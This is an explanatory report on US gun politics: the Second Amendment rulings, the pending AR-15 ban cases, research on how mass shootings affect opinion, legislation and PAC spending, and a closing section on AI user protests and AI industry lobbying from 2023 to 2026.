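In 2008, the Supreme Court struck down Washington, D.C.'s handgun ban by 5 votes to 4 in *District of Columbia v. Heller*. A small group of libertarian lawyers brought the case, and the NRA at first worried that they would lose and leave gun owners worse off. The Court held that the Second Amendment protects a right to keep a handgun at home for self-defense. It also said that the right had limits and covered weapons "in common use" but not "dangerous and unusual" ones. Two years later, it applied the right to state and local laws.

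Lower courts still upheld most gun laws. They usually weighed the burden on gun owners against the government's interest in preventing deaths, so a state could defend a ban with evidence from mass shootings. The Supreme Court ended that approach in June 2022 with *New York State Rifle & Pistol Association v. Bruen*, a case brought by the NRA's New York affiliate. When a law restricts conduct covered by the Second Amendment's text, the government must now show that the law fits the country's historical tradition of gun regulation, and evidence that it would save lives is not enough.

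All three justices Trump had appointed joined the majority in *Bruen*. The NRA had spent heavily to elect him in 2016, and those appointments kept benefiting gun owners after the group's membership began to fall. This was a lasting gain in legal protection, though no mass shooting had caused it.

The Court has not always sided with gun owners. In 2024 it ruled 8 to 1 that the government can disarm people under domestic violence restraining orders. A week earlier, it had voted 6 to 3 to strike down the federal bump stock ban that followed the Las Vegas shooting. That ruling depended on the wording of the 1934 machine gun law, not the Second Amendment, so Congress could still ban bump stocks with a new law.

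### The AR-15 cases

On June 30, 2026, the Court agreed to hear two cases on whether governments can ban AR-15s. *Viramontes v. Cook County* challenges a 1993 ban in the county that includes Chicago, and *Grant v. Higgins* challenges Connecticut's ban, which the state strengthened after Sandy Hook. The Second Amendment Foundation helped bring both cases. Its partner in *Grant* was the Connecticut Citizens Defense League, whose applications had jumped after Parkland.

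The Connecticut challengers had asked about rifles "in common use for lawful purposes" (U.S. Supreme Court, *Grant v. Higgins*, 2026). The Court instead chose the question from the Cook County case, which is whether the Constitution guarantees a right to possess AR-15s and similar semiautomatic rifles (U.S. Supreme Court, *Viramontes v. Cook County, IL*, 2026). That wording did not commit the justices to treating common use as the test.

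They argued about it anyway on December 2. Peter Patterson, representing the gun owners, called the case a "straightforward application" of *Heller* (Henderson, 2026, *AR-15 Bans*). He argued that millions of Americans own these rifles and that the country has no tradition of banning guns that law-abiding people commonly use. The Trump administration supported him. Its lawyer, John Sauer, added that states could still have other gun laws, including red-flag laws (Bragg, 2026, *Supreme Court asks*).

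Elizabeth Prelogar defended the bans by arguing that governments have long prohibited unusually dangerous weapons. She called the injuries from these rifles "catastrophic" and told the justices that the gunmen in the great majority of mass shootings use them. The second claim is doubtful as a general statement. Bragg cites a 2025 study in a JAMA journal that found assault weapons in roughly 30% of fatal public mass shootings between 1966 and 2023. Prelogar's claim is stronger for the deadliest recent attacks, including Las Vegas, Orlando, Sandy Hook and Uvalde.

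The challengers stressed that handguns kill far more people than rifles do. In 2024 rifles of all kinds accounted for 3% of gun murders and nonnegligent manslaughters, and handguns for 53%. In many of the remaining cases, police did not report the type of gun. Justice Samuel Alito asked why a state should be able to ban semiautomatic rifles when it cannot ban semiautomatic handguns. Justice Clarence Thomas doubted that the old laws Prelogar cited were comparable. One concerned the slungshot, a weight on a cord.

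If common use is the test, surges in gun buying have a legal effect as well as a political one. Americans bought millions of extra guns after Sandy Hook and San Bernardino, and some were AR-15s, which made the rifle more common. Chief Justice John Roberts asked whether Connecticut could have passed a similar ban in 1990, when fewer people owned such rifles. Under a test based on ownership, a state could ban a new weapon early but not after it became popular. The surges were probably not decisive, though, because AR-15 sales had been growing for years before Sandy Hook.

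Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested asking instead whether a weapon is suitable for self-defense and militia service. A semiautomatic rifle would meet that standard "the day it is put on the market," he said, so an early ban would fail too. Justice Amy Coney Barrett questioned whether ownership numbers should override legislators' judgment. She wondered whether a state could heavily tax or otherwise regulate a popular gun even if it could not ban it. But she told Prelogar that she did not see how the governments' test could get around *Heller*.

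Justices Thomas, Alito, Gorsuch and Brett Kavanaugh had already shown interest in the challengers' side. In 2025 Kavanaugh wrote that there was "a strong argument" that AR-15s are in common use, according to the Duke Center for Firearms Law's *Cert Alert* (2026). If all four vote against the bans, the challengers need only Barrett's or Roberts's vote for a majority.

Reporters disagreed about how likely the Court was to strike down the bans. ABC News' *Supreme Court appears likely to strike bans on AR-15 assault-style guns* (2026) reported a probable majority against them, while CBS News' *Supreme Court appears closely split over constitutionality of AR-15 bans* (2026) described the outcome as uncertain. Ford's *The Supreme Court Is Closely Divided on AR-15 Bans* (2026) described the Court as generally skeptical of the bans, but Roberts and Barrett as reluctant to accept the challengers'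 reasoning.

The Court will probably rule by early July 2027, and both bans remain in force until it does. A ruling against them would threaten similar laws in about a dozen states, including the one Illinois passed in January 2023, six months after a gunman killed seven people at a Fourth of July parade in Highland Park. Seidel reports in *Assault weapons ban case could hinge on two 2nd Amendment rulings* that six survivors of that attack asked the justices to uphold the bans.

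The scope of the ruling may matter as much as who wins. Kris Brown, president of Brady, told Bragg that the Court could protect AR-15s because they are so popular and leave other gun laws alone. It could also set a stricter standard that limits on large magazines might fail. Connecticut officials say they expect to win, but Attorney General William Tong declined to discuss what a loss would mean for the state's other gun laws (Polansky, 2026, *Ahead of SCOTUS arguments, CT officials stand behind assault weapons ban*).

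## What studies through 2026 found about opinion, laws and campaign money

Most of the evidence so far comes from famous shootings such as Sandy Hook and Parkland, which may not be typical. Researchers have also studied dozens or hundreds of shootings together to see what usually follows. They found that Republican legislatures passed more laws loosening gun rules after a mass shooting, and that campaign donations rose sharply in some close House races after a school shooting. They found much less change in voters' opinions or individual legislators' votes.

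### Opinion near a shooting

Newman and Hartman, in *Mass Shootings and Public Support for Gun Control* (2019), matched the locations of mass shootings with a large national survey. People who lived closer to a shooting were more likely to want stricter gun laws, whether they were Republicans or Democrats. The difference was larger when shootings were recent, repeated or especially deadly.

Comparing people by their distance from a mass shooting can mislead, because shootings tend to happen where many people live, and city residents tend to favor gun control anyway. Researchers can avoid most of this problem by using a panel, in which they interview the same people more than once. Newman and Hartman also found the same pattern in a panel.

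Barney and Schaffner's *Reexamining the Effect of Mass Shootings on Public Support for Gun Control* (2019) also used panel data but found that Democrats living near a shooting became more favorable to gun control, while Republicans living near one became less favorable. If that is right, some of the backlash happens in public opinion and not only in organized groups.

Newman and Hartman replied that many people in the panel had lived near an earlier shooting before their first interview. Suppose a woman near Denver began to support stricter gun laws after Columbine in 1999. If researchers first interviewed her in 2010 and again after the Aurora theater shooting in 2012, she would give the same answer both times, and shootings would seem to have had no effect on her. After accounting for earlier exposure, Newman and Hartman again found that a nearby shooting increased support for stricter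 laws.

In *Critical Events and Attitude Change* (2019), Rogowski and Tucker compared answers from the same national sample before and after the Sandy Hook massacre. Support for gun control did not rise, and the parties did not move apart. Their explanation is that when politicians are already divided over an issue, people interpret a new event to fit their own side. However, a 2021 study in the sociology journal *Socius* found that school shootings moved both Democrats and Republicans toward supporting stricter gun laws.

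These studies cover different years and shootings, and some measure the effect of living nearby while others look at the whole country, so their findings do not always conflict. None found that shootings turn the public as a whole against gun control. Only Barney and Schaffner found any sign of a backlash, among Republicans, and Newman and Hartman dispute their analysis.

Shootings have a clearer effect on what people do in the first few days. Reny, Newman and colleagues (2023), in *Public mass shootings cause large surges in Americans’ engagement with gun policy*, compared activity just before and after a series of shootings. Signatures on large gun-control petitions jumped after heavily publicized shootings but hardly changed after the others. The biggest jump followed the attacks in Gilroy, El Paso and Dayton, which took place within about a week in 2019.

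Gun-rights petitions showed no such pattern. Signatures on one of them rose after the Orlando nightclub shooting and fell after a shooting at a FedEx building in Indianapolis, and the average effect was close to zero. At least on petitions, reformers responded far more than gun owners in the first days after a famous shooting.

*Firearm Safety in a Country of Arms* cites data showing that interest in gun reform peaks in the four days after a mass shooting and then declines. Politicians may lose interest even faster. *How do mass shootings shape the social media discourse on guns*, a study of posts on X by members of Congress, found that deadlier shootings led to more posts about guns, but that the effect may last only two days.

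### Elections and the problem of comparison

To find out whether a shooting changed an election, researchers have to estimate what would have happened without it, usually with a method called difference-in-differences. Suppose the Democratic vote share rises from 50% to 54% in a county after a school shooting, and from 48% to 50% over the same period in counties without one. Researchers using this method would attribute the extra two-point rise in the first county to the shooting.

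This method works only if all the counties would have moved in parallel without the shooting. If the first county was already becoming more Democratic because young families were moving in, the estimated effect of the shooting would wrongly include that change.

This problem came up in research on school shootings. PoliSciData's *Gun Violence Shockwaves Fail To Sway Elections Despite Media Focus* describes a 2020 study in which Hassell, Holbein and Matthew Baldwin combined official records of voter registration and turnout with the results of local, state and federal elections. They found that school shootings had no measurable effect on registration, turnout or election results. Two years later, García-Montoya, Arjona and Lacombe also found no effect on turnout, but reported that the Democratic vote share rose by almost five points in counties that had a school shooting.

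Hassell and Holbein reanalyzed the question in 2025 and concluded that the large effects came from comparing counties that were already on different paths. Once they corrected for this, little remained of the five-point Democratic gain, which would have been enough to decide many elections.

Mass shootings may still raise turnout nearby. PsyPost's *Mass shootings increase local voter turnout but do not shift presidential choices* reports on a study by Kelsey Shoub and Kevin Morris of shootings in the six months before or after the 2016 and 2020 elections. They defined a mass shooting broadly, as one in which at least four people were shot, whether or not they died. More people voted near the shootings, but support for the presidential candidates did not shift.

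A senator who votes against a popular gun bill after a shooting therefore has little reason to expect to lose many votes for it. That gives opponents of gun control an advantage even if they recruit no new members.

### Gun bills and gun laws

Poliquin and colleagues used difference-in-differences to study the 20,409 gun bills and 3,199 gun laws from all fifty states between 1990 and 2014. They compared each state's gun legislation in the year after a mass shooting with its legislation in other years and with other states' legislation at the time.

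A mass shooting increased the number of gun bills introduced in a state by 15% over the following year, or about 2.4 bills in an average state. This count includes both bills to loosen gun laws and bills to tighten them. Shootings with more television coverage were followed by more bills, but the deadliest shootings also got the most coverage, so the effects of coverage and deaths are hard to separate. By a rough estimate, it would take about 125 ordinary gun murders to produce as many bills as one death in a mass shooting.

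The researchers hired eight people to read short summaries of the new laws. Two readers independently classified each law as tightening gun restrictions, loosening them, both, neither or unclear. The readers did not know what the study was about, and the summaries did not name the state, the year or the party in power.

Republican-controlled legislatures passed 115% more laws loosening gun restrictions in the year after a mass shooting. Democratic-controlled legislatures showed no clear change in either direction. Some press reports give the Republican increase as 75%, which comes from the first version of the study, released in 2016.

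In 2019, for example, the year after a shooting at Santa Fe High School, Texas expanded a program that trains school employees to carry guns. Tony Tinderholt, a Republican legislator, argued that "what stops people with guns is other people with guns." Suzanna Hupp made the same argument after the Killeen shooting, and Republicans can use it to present a law that loosens gun restrictions as a response to a shooting.

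A 115% rise amounts to few additional laws because loosening laws were rare. The average state passed 0.25 a year, or one every four years. From that average, the increase would be about 0.29 laws, or one additional law for every three or four mass shootings. Republican legislatures passed such laws more often than average, so their increase may be somewhat larger. The estimate is also imprecise, as the study's figures are consistent with an increase of anywhere from about a third to 270%.

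The way the study classified laws adds more uncertainty, because its two readers chose the same category for only 52% of them. The researchers kept a law only when both readers agreed that it tightened or loosened gun rules, which left 872 tightening laws and 312 loosening laws. When the readers agreed, their choice nearly always matched the researchers' own, so the laws in the analysis are probably in the right category. But the study leaves out more than 60% of the laws that states passed, including all those too complicated or vague for the readers to agree on.

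The study is too imprecise to show whether Democratic legislatures pass more laws tightening gun control after a mass shooting. Its range runs from about 24% fewer such laws to 33% more. After shootings that killed ten or more people, tightening laws increased under both parties, but such shootings are so rare that this finding depends on only 11 cases, each one state in one year. Florida's 2018 law, which came after the period the study covers, fits the same pattern.

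States also passed nearly three times as many laws tightening gun rules as loosening them over the whole period. Gun control was therefore not losing everywhere, even if mass shootings led mainly to loosening in Republican states. But each law counts equally in this comparison, whether it is a major ban or a small change in penalties, so the totals cannot show which side gained more.

The method also misses any response that spreads across the country. Colorado and New York passed gun laws partly because of Sandy Hook, but the study measures only a shooting's effect on the state where it happened. If a massacre in one state leads many others to act in the same year, the model treats the change as a national trend.

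### How legislators vote

States might loosen gun laws more often after a mass shooting because individual Republican legislators become more opposed to gun control. Chen and Kappelman (2026), in *Are Politicians Responsive to Mass Shootings?*, tested whether legislators of either party change how they vote after a shooting. They studied 14,585 state legislators from 2011 to 2022. To classify more than 15,000 bills as strengthening or weakening gun laws, they used ratings by the Giffords Law Center, a gun-control organization.

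Chen and Kappelman used these ratings and the legislators' votes to calculate a yearly score for each person. If *p* is the probability that the first legislator in a pair supports gun control more than the second, the difference between their scores is the natural logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*). Two legislators with the same score are equally likely to be the stronger supporter. If their scores differ by one point, the one with the higher score has about a 73% chance of being the stronger supporter. Chen and Kappelman then adjusted the scores to a general scale of political ideology to compare different years.

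The main analysis covers 53 mass shootings in the districts of 90 legislators. After a shooting, these legislators' scores changed by an average of 0.024 compared with those of legislators who never had one in their district. That is almost no change, since the typical spread between legislators is 0.732. The data rules out an average shift larger than about a fifth of that spread. The result was much the same for Democrats and Republicans, for school shootings, and for shootings that killed nine or more people.

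Connecticut's Republican Senate leader, John McKinney, seemed to be an exception, but Sandy Hook may not explain his shift toward gun control. He represented Newtown and helped negotiate the state's strict gun law after the shooting. His score moved from 0.398 in 2011 to −0.972 in 2012 and −0.997 in 2013. Nearly all of that change appears in the 2012 figure, and the shooting took place in mid-December that year. Chen and Kappelman also found that shifts as large as his were about as common among legislators whose districts had no mass shooting.

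Chen and Kappelman interviewed five California legislators who had experienced a shooting in their districts. Several wanted to use the attention to get something done. One Republican said party leaders had warned that each tweet about gun control would force the party to spend a million dollars defending the seat in the next election. Chen and Kappelman could not confirm the warning, but found that the legislator posted nothing about gun bills for 181 days after the shooting.

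### How laws can change when votes do not

This is compatible with the finding that loosening laws doubled, because the two studies measure different things. For example, a chamber with 60 Republicans and 40 Democrats might pass one loosening bill a year on a party-line vote. If Republican leaders bring two such bills to the floor after a mass shooting, and both pass 60 to 40, the number of loosening laws doubles although every member votes as before.

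In this example, the shooting affects which bills get a vote, a choice largely controlled by party leaders and committee chairs. Poliquin and colleagues would detect the change because they counted laws, but Chen and Kappelman would miss it because they measured how members voted on the bills that came up. The increase in bills after a shooting was largest under Republicans, who introduced 48% more.

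The difference could also have other causes. The two studies overlap only from 2011 to 2014, and the parties were further apart on guns by the end of the period the later study covers. Chen and Kappelman's scores also depend on how legislators compare with their colleagues in the same state. If nearly everyone in a legislature moved in the same direction after a shooting, much of that change would not appear in the scores.

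A shooting can therefore strengthen legal protection for gun rights without changing anyone's mind, as long as a legislative majority already supports gun rights and the shooting gives it a reason to act. Where Democrats are in control, shootings should lead to stricter gun laws, as happened in Colorado in 2013, when the legislature passed them without a single Republican vote. Poliquin and colleagues did not find that this happens generally, but they may have had too little data to detect it.

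### Campaign money after school shootings

More gun owners give money after a shooting, even if few sign petitions. *School shootings increase NRA donations* (Roemer 2023) used difference-in-differences to analyze 225,000 donations to the NRA's political action committee (PAC), which raises money to spend on elections. It found that both the number of donors and the amount they gave increased substantially after school shootings. This is some of the best evidence of counter-mobilization among ordinary supporters, because it covers many shootings and does not rely on the NRA's own membership claims.

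*School Shootings and the Strategic Contributions of Gun Policy PACs* (Baldwin, Iwasaki and Donohue, 2026) studied where these PACs spend their money by matching their contributions in US House races since 2000 with fatal school shootings in the same districts. The contributions include direct donations, which the law limits to $5,000 per candidate, and independent spending to help a candidate, which has no limit.

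After a fatal school shooting, pro-gun PACs increased their contributions by 31% and gun-safety PACs by 20%. The increases were concentrated in districts where the candidates were within five percentage points of each other. When the shooting took place within two months of Election Day, the increases were 2,820% for pro-gun PACs and 917% for gun-safety PACs. Neither side's contributions changed significantly after school shootings in which nobody died, or after mass shootings in general.

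The published summary gives no average dollar amount, so the table applies these percentages to an assumed $10,000 that each side would otherwise have spent.

| Illustration, starting from $10,000 | Extra pro-gun money | Extra gun-safety money |
|---|---|---|
| After any fatal school shooting | $3,100 | $2,000 |
| After one within two months of Election Day | $282,000 | $91,700 |

The second row depends heavily on the starting amount. If gun-safety PACs would normally have spent $30,000, their 917% increase would be about $275,000, nearly the same as the other side's. This may be why accounts of the study differ. Giffords' *The Gun Lobby Spends Big to Stop Reforms After Mass Shootings* says pro-gun money consistently outpaced gun-safety money. Takuma Iwasaki, one of the researchers, says in Stanford Law School's *After Fatal School Shootings, Campaign Cash Surges—and Congress Stays Stuck*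 that the two sides now act at "nearly the same scale" in the closest districts.

An earlier draft, *Financial Firepower* (Baldwin, Iwasaki and Donohue, 2025), estimated a 30% increase in dollars from pro-gun PACs and an increase of 0.026 contributions a month, or about one extra contribution to a district every three years. It counted only months in which these PACs' contributions to a district totaled at least $10,000. If each extra contribution were worth $10,000, a district would receive roughly $6,200 more over the two years studied. If each were worth $100,000, it would receive about $62,000 more.

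The very large percentages near elections are also partly a result of the method. The researchers used the logarithm of the dollar amounts, and their sample appears to include months with no qualifying contribution. Zero has no logarithm, so they would have had to replace it with some small number. A district that went from nothing to one large contribution would then show a very large percentage increase.

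There were also few cases. The draft covers 503 fatal school shootings, but most were in districts without close elections. In the districts with close elections, the months after a shooting add up to about 11 two-year periods, and only some of those shootings happened near an election. The estimates also changed considerably during the research. For pro-gun PACs near an election, the draft gave an increase of 1,730% rather than 2,820%. For gun-safety PACs, Eric Baldwin reported nearly 4,000% in Stanford Law School's *Guns, Money, and Mass Shootings* (2025), a few months before the study was published with a figure of 917%. It seems fairly safe to say that money increased sharply, but the exact percentages do not deserve much weight.

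When the researchers included all House districts and contributions of every size, they found no effect. They argue that small donations follow a routine schedule, while large sums show a deliberate response. That argument is reasonable, but it limits the finding to a small part of campaign spending. They also found no increase in contributions to Senate candidates, governors or attorneys general.

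### What the money was responding to

John Donohue, another of the researchers, thinks pro-gun PACs spend after fatal school shootings because those are the events most likely to turn voters against them. If so, the deadliest school shootings should bring in the most money, but in the draft's results, contributions rose by 40% after shootings that killed exactly one person and did not clearly change after those that killed two or more. About 80% of the fatal school shootings in close districts killed one person, so there may have been too few deadlier ones to detect a change.

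Most of the shootings behind the study's main result killed one person and would not count as mass shootings under Poliquin and colleagues' definition, so the study provides little evidence about massacres like Sandy Hook or Uvalde.

Pro-gun PACs may also be responding to their opponents. Baldwin said in the 2025 interview that gun-safety PACs were far less active before the Parkland shooting, and that pro-gun groups want to offset whatever the other side spends. Each side may now be raising more money because the other does. The published study found that the two surges canceled each other out and had no measurable effect on who won. Baldwin considers this a stalemate that favors the gun lobby, because existing laws stay in place.

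Some other donors give less after a shooting. *The Price of Political Ties* (Baldwin, Iwasaki and colleagues, 2026) found that PACs run by ordinary corporations cut their contributions to Republican candidates by 70.3% after a fatal school shooting in a close district. They made no cut in safe Republican districts. Companies that sell directly to consumers cut back more. The PACs did not redirect the money to Democrats, and their giving to Republicans returned to normal within nine months.

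Delta and Hertz had a similar reason to end their discounts for NRA members after Parkland, since customers might have blamed them for their ties to the group. Republican candidates do lose some business support for a few months after a shooting. But a company that resumes its donations before the next election has not permanently left the coalition.

### Money against opinion

Campaign money may have more influence in the states, where most gun laws pass. *Loaded Chambers* (Iwasaki, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) compared 25 years of campaign contributions with changes in state gun laws and estimates of what each state's residents wanted. It focused on states where one party held the governorship and both chambers of the legislature.

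Pro-gun contributions led to looser laws where Republicans had full control, and gun-safety contributions led to tighter laws where Democrats did. Public opinion did not predict changes in the law under either party when the researchers tried to separate its effect from other causes. They conclude that organized interests, rather than voters' preferences, drive American gun policy.

Their own figures on background checks are less one-sided. All 12 states where at least 90% of residents support universal checks have adopted them, but only eight of the 36 states where support is between 80% and 90% have. States with higher support were therefore more likely to adopt the checks, though this doesn't prove that opinion caused the laws, because the states with the highest support are probably also more Democratic. It is more striking that 28 states have not required the checks even though at least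 80% of their residents want them.

A state can loosen its gun laws even when a large majority objects, as Tennessee did in 2021 when its Republican legislature let most adults carry handguns without a permit. *Firearm Safety in a Country of Arms* mentions a claim that 84% of Tennesseans disapproved of the bill. Before the bill passed, pastors representing nearly 800 faith-based organizations joined doctors and gun-safety advocates to protest at the state capitol.

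Donohue thinks the money ultimately serves gun sellers and manufacturers. He notes that the NRA opposes universal background checks even though most of its members tell pollsters they support them. Sellers have an interest in fewer restrictions, but most of the 27 pro-gun PACs listed in the 2025 draft belong to groups such as the NRA, Gun Owners of America and state rifle associations. Only a few belong to companies such as Smith & Wesson. NRA members who support background checks may not care enough to quit over the NRA's opposition. The intensity gap suggests that legislators have more reason to worry about the members who would be angry if the checks passed.

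### Counter-mobilization and other explanations

Gun owners' reaction to the threat of reform is only one possible reason that mass shootings rarely lead to strict laws. Party division, the number of points at which a bill can be blocked, and the weakness of the gun-control movement could each produce the same result without a backlash.

Party division is the most serious rival explanation. Over several decades, opponents of gun control gathered in the Republican Party and supporters in the Democratic Party, which political scientists call partisan sorting. After this sorting, the party in power largely determines what follows a shooting. This fits the rise in laws loosening gun control under Republicans, the lack of change in individual legislators' votes, and the finding that money changes the law mainly where the governing party already agrees with the donors.

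Poliquin and colleagues also tested whether states with more gun owners loosened their laws more after a shooting, as would be expected if pressure from gun owners caused the loosening. They estimated gun ownership from the share of suicides that involve a gun, and found no such relationship. The test is rough, because an organized minority could have a lot of influence even in a state with relatively few gun owners. Still, the result supports party control as an explanation more than pressure from gun owners in general.

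But partisan sorting cannot explain why people suddenly join or give money. The parties were just as divided before Sandy Hook as after it, yet the NRA's income from dues rose sharply the next year. The NRA also helped cause the sorting by campaigning against Democrats like Tom Foley. *Firearm Safety in a Country of Arms* argues that years of mobilizing voters around gun rights helped Republicans win legislatures, appoint sympathetic judges and draw favorable districts, until their power no longer depended much on public opinion.

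The gun groups may now matter less to Republican politicians. In *The Gun Lobby’s Influence Over GOP Nominating Contests Has Collapsed*, Giffords argues that in 2026 the groups' support did not help candidates in Republican primaries and their opposition did not defeat anyone. Giffords hopes to win over Republican officeholders with this argument, so it has reason to overstate its case.

Veto points explain inaction in Congress much better than in the states. The 60-vote rule stopped the Manchin–Toomey bill, but most state legislatures can pass a gun bill with a simple majority. Even so, 28 states with very high public support for universal background checks still do not require them. Veto points also make it harder to loosen gun laws, so they cannot explain why more laws loosening gun rules passed after shootings.

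Ballot measures bypass party leaders, lobbyists, donors and formal veto points, so the successful measures in Colorado, Oregon and Maine do not show which of these had been blocking the laws.

The weakness of the gun-control movement, which Kristin Goss emphasizes, explained more before Sandy Hook than it does now. UCLA Anderson Review describes how the movement became better organized and funded with Everytown for Gun Safety, the organization backed by Michael Bloomberg, whose spending helped elect a Democratic legislature in Virginia that passed new gun laws. The stronger movement has won more in states controlled by Democrats but has had little success in states controlled by Republicans, which again suggests that party control is a bigger obstacle than the movement's weakness.

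There is good evidence that mass shootings mobilize opponents of gun control, but only weak evidence that this mobilization changes how legislators vote. NRA donations and dues rose after several shootings, and pro-gun PACs sent more money to close House races after some of them. But nobody has shown that the money or the members changed a particular vote. Baldwin and colleagues found that the money had no effect on who won, and they say they did not test whether the candidates who received it acted differently in Congress.

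Party control therefore best explains which gun laws states have passed after shootings since about 2010. Counter-mobilization better explains why the NRA grew after Sandy Hook, and it probably helped divide the parties in the first place. It may have mattered most in the 1990s, when both parties still had members who could be persuaded.

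## 2023 to 2026: how AI users and companies have responded to limits and accidents

AI users have protested loudly at least twice when they lost something they valued, both times against a company, not a government. AI companies have organized against proposed laws, with far more money than the users had. But some of them also fund campaigns for regulation, and in 2026 the heads of several called for a slowdown.

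### Replika users, 2023

Replika is an app that offers a chatbot as a friend or romantic partner. In February 2023 its maker removed erotic roleplay, a feature for paying subscribers, over concerns that children might be exposed to it. Chatbots that used to flirt back now replied, "let's change the subject." According to *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (2024), roughly half of Replika's users were in a romantic relationship with their chatbot.

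Users filled Replika's Reddit forum with angry and grieving posts. Many felt that both the chatbot and the company had betrayed them, according to *AI Gossip* (2025). They wanted the chatbot's old behavior back, and the company eventually restored some of it for paying users. Nobody has a good count of how many people took part.

Italy's data protection authority had ordered Replika that month to stop using Italians' personal data, partly because of the risk to children, but users mostly blamed the company.

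### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

On August 7, 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT and took GPT-4o away from most users. GPT-4o had been the default for more than a year, and some people had built their work around it or thought of it as a friend. They protested on X under the hashtag #keep4o, and within days OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, brought the model back as an option.

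In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) analyzed 1,482 English-language posts from the first nine days, written by just 381 accounts. About 27% of the posts expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and 13% described depending on it for work or other tasks. One user wrote that being able to "pick who I talk to" was a basic right. Lai concludes that the loss of choice turned private complaints into a collective protest about rights, because complaints about lost choice and talk of rights tended to appear in the same posts. That overlap can't show which came first, and someone angry about losing a choice is likely to mention rights anyway.

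The campaign continued after OpenAI gave in. For *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, Wu (2026) collected 61,846 original posts in 38 languages from 6,270 accounts, dated August 2025 to March 2026. That is about ten posts per account, so a fairly small group did a lot of posting. The table shows what users asked for in the 27,560 posts that made a specific demand, and a post could make more than one.

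| Demand | Posts | Share of posts with a demand |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI should explain its changes and take responsibility for them | 12,748 | 46% |
| Restore or keep GPT-4o | 11,613 | 42% |
| Stop altering the model's behavior or switching users to another model | 5,746 | 21% |
| Give users more control over which model they use | 5,463 | 20% |
| Stop stigmatizing GPT-4o's users | 3,563 | 13% |
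| Recognize the rights or welfare of users or of AI | 3,371 | 12% |
| Give fair notice and an adequate replacement | 3,203 | 12% |
| Preserve the model for long-term or independent use | 976 | 4% |
| Pay compensation or offer other redress | 311 | 1% |

These percentages are approximate, because Wu used another OpenAI model, GPT-4o mini, to sort the posts and had not yet checked its classification of demands against human readers. Still, most of the demands were clearly directed at OpenAI. A small group wanted a way to keep the model regardless of what the company decided, and some of them asked OpenAI to release its weights so they could run it themselves.

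OpenAI announced on January 29, 2026, that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT, and did so on February 13. Posting under the hashtag reached its highest level of the period, but this time the company did not reverse its decision. It said that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. Given how many people used ChatGPT, that was probably several hundred thousand users, most of whom never posted under the hashtag.

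The August protest may have worked better because OpenAI had given users no time to adjust, whereas in February they had two weeks' notice and had known for months that OpenAI might retire the model. OpenAI had also come to see some users' attachment as a safety problem. It listed a reduction in "unhealthy levels of emotional reliance" among GPT-5's improvements. A member of its technical staff who posts as "roon" called GPT-4o "insufficiently aligned" and hoped it would die soon.

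### California's SB 1047

Companies and investors were fighting proposed AI laws by 2024. That year Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, sponsored SB 1047, a California bill covering models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required their developers to write safety plans and be able to shut the models down, and it would have let the state sue them if a model caused a catastrophe.

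OpenAI, Google, Meta and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed the bill. Opponents warned that it would hurt startups and discourage companies from releasing open-weight models, since a developer cannot shut down a copy on someone else's computer. Wiener changed the bill so that the shutdown rule applied only to copies the developer controlled. Very few startups could spend $100 million on training a model, although many built products on models released by companies that could. In 1934, the NRA had similarly told rifle owners that a bill about other guns would eventually affect them.

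Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tentatively supported an amended version of the bill. The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. He thought it was too broad and might stifle innovation, according to Rogelberg (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*. A year later he signed a narrower law that Anthropic had endorsed. It requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents.

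### Leading the Future and Public First

In August 2025 a group of investors and executives launched Leading the Future, a super PAC, which can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but cannot give money directly to candidates. It supports light regulation and a single set of national rules overriding state laws. Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology trade group, told Rogelberg that the PAC was a direct response to Anthropic's support for state legislation. If he is right, support for regulation provoked organized opposition without any disaster.

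The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave Leading the Future $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, are also among its largest donors, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Leading the Future funds one super PAC that backs Democrats and another that backs Republicans. An affiliated nonprofit does not have to name its donors. Citation Needed, a newsletter by the technology writer Molly White, describes the arrangement as a copy of Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC network. Leading the Future and Fairshake share a strategist.

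By April 2026, Leading the Future said that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). Election filings through the summer, however, showed $75.8 million in its three super PACs. Some of the difference may be pledges or money held by the nonprofit.

Public First, a network that supports stronger AI safeguards, formed a few months after its rival, Leading the Future. In February 2026, Anthropic announced a $20 million donation to Public First's affiliated nonprofit and said it did not want to "sit on the sidelines" (WYSU, 2026). *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic barred the nonprofit from spending the donation on elections, but that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, personally gave $1 million to the super PAC network. Meta funds its own super PACs in Texas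 and California and backs another with Google, according to *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (Michigan Public, 2026).

None of these groups is a membership organization like the NRA, and their advertising did little to recruit AI users to a cause. Fortune (2026) reported that the television ads and fliers AI and cryptocurrency firms paid for in the Illinois primaries in March "only occasionally alluded to their industries."

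### What the money achieved in 2026

The two networks fought hardest over Alex Bores, a state assemblyman who ran for Congress in Manhattan. Bores had co-written New York's RAISE Act, a safety law for advanced AI. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him in the June Democratic primary, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Other groups that favor AI regulation also backed him, and Rogelberg puts the total from both sides at $27 million.

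Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who took 39% of the vote and then promised to pursue the same AI rules. Leading the Future had helped defeat Bores, but Lasher was the favorite anyway and had a $10 million contribution from Michael Bloomberg, the gun-control donor. Kovacevich thinks Leading the Future spent the money partly to warn other politicians that they could expect to become targets if they led a push for regulation without consulting the industry. The NRA sent a similar warning when it campaigned against Tom Foley in 1994.

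Doug Fiefia, a Utah Republican, resisted White House pressure over an AI bill and still won his primary, held on the same day as the Manhattan vote, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026).

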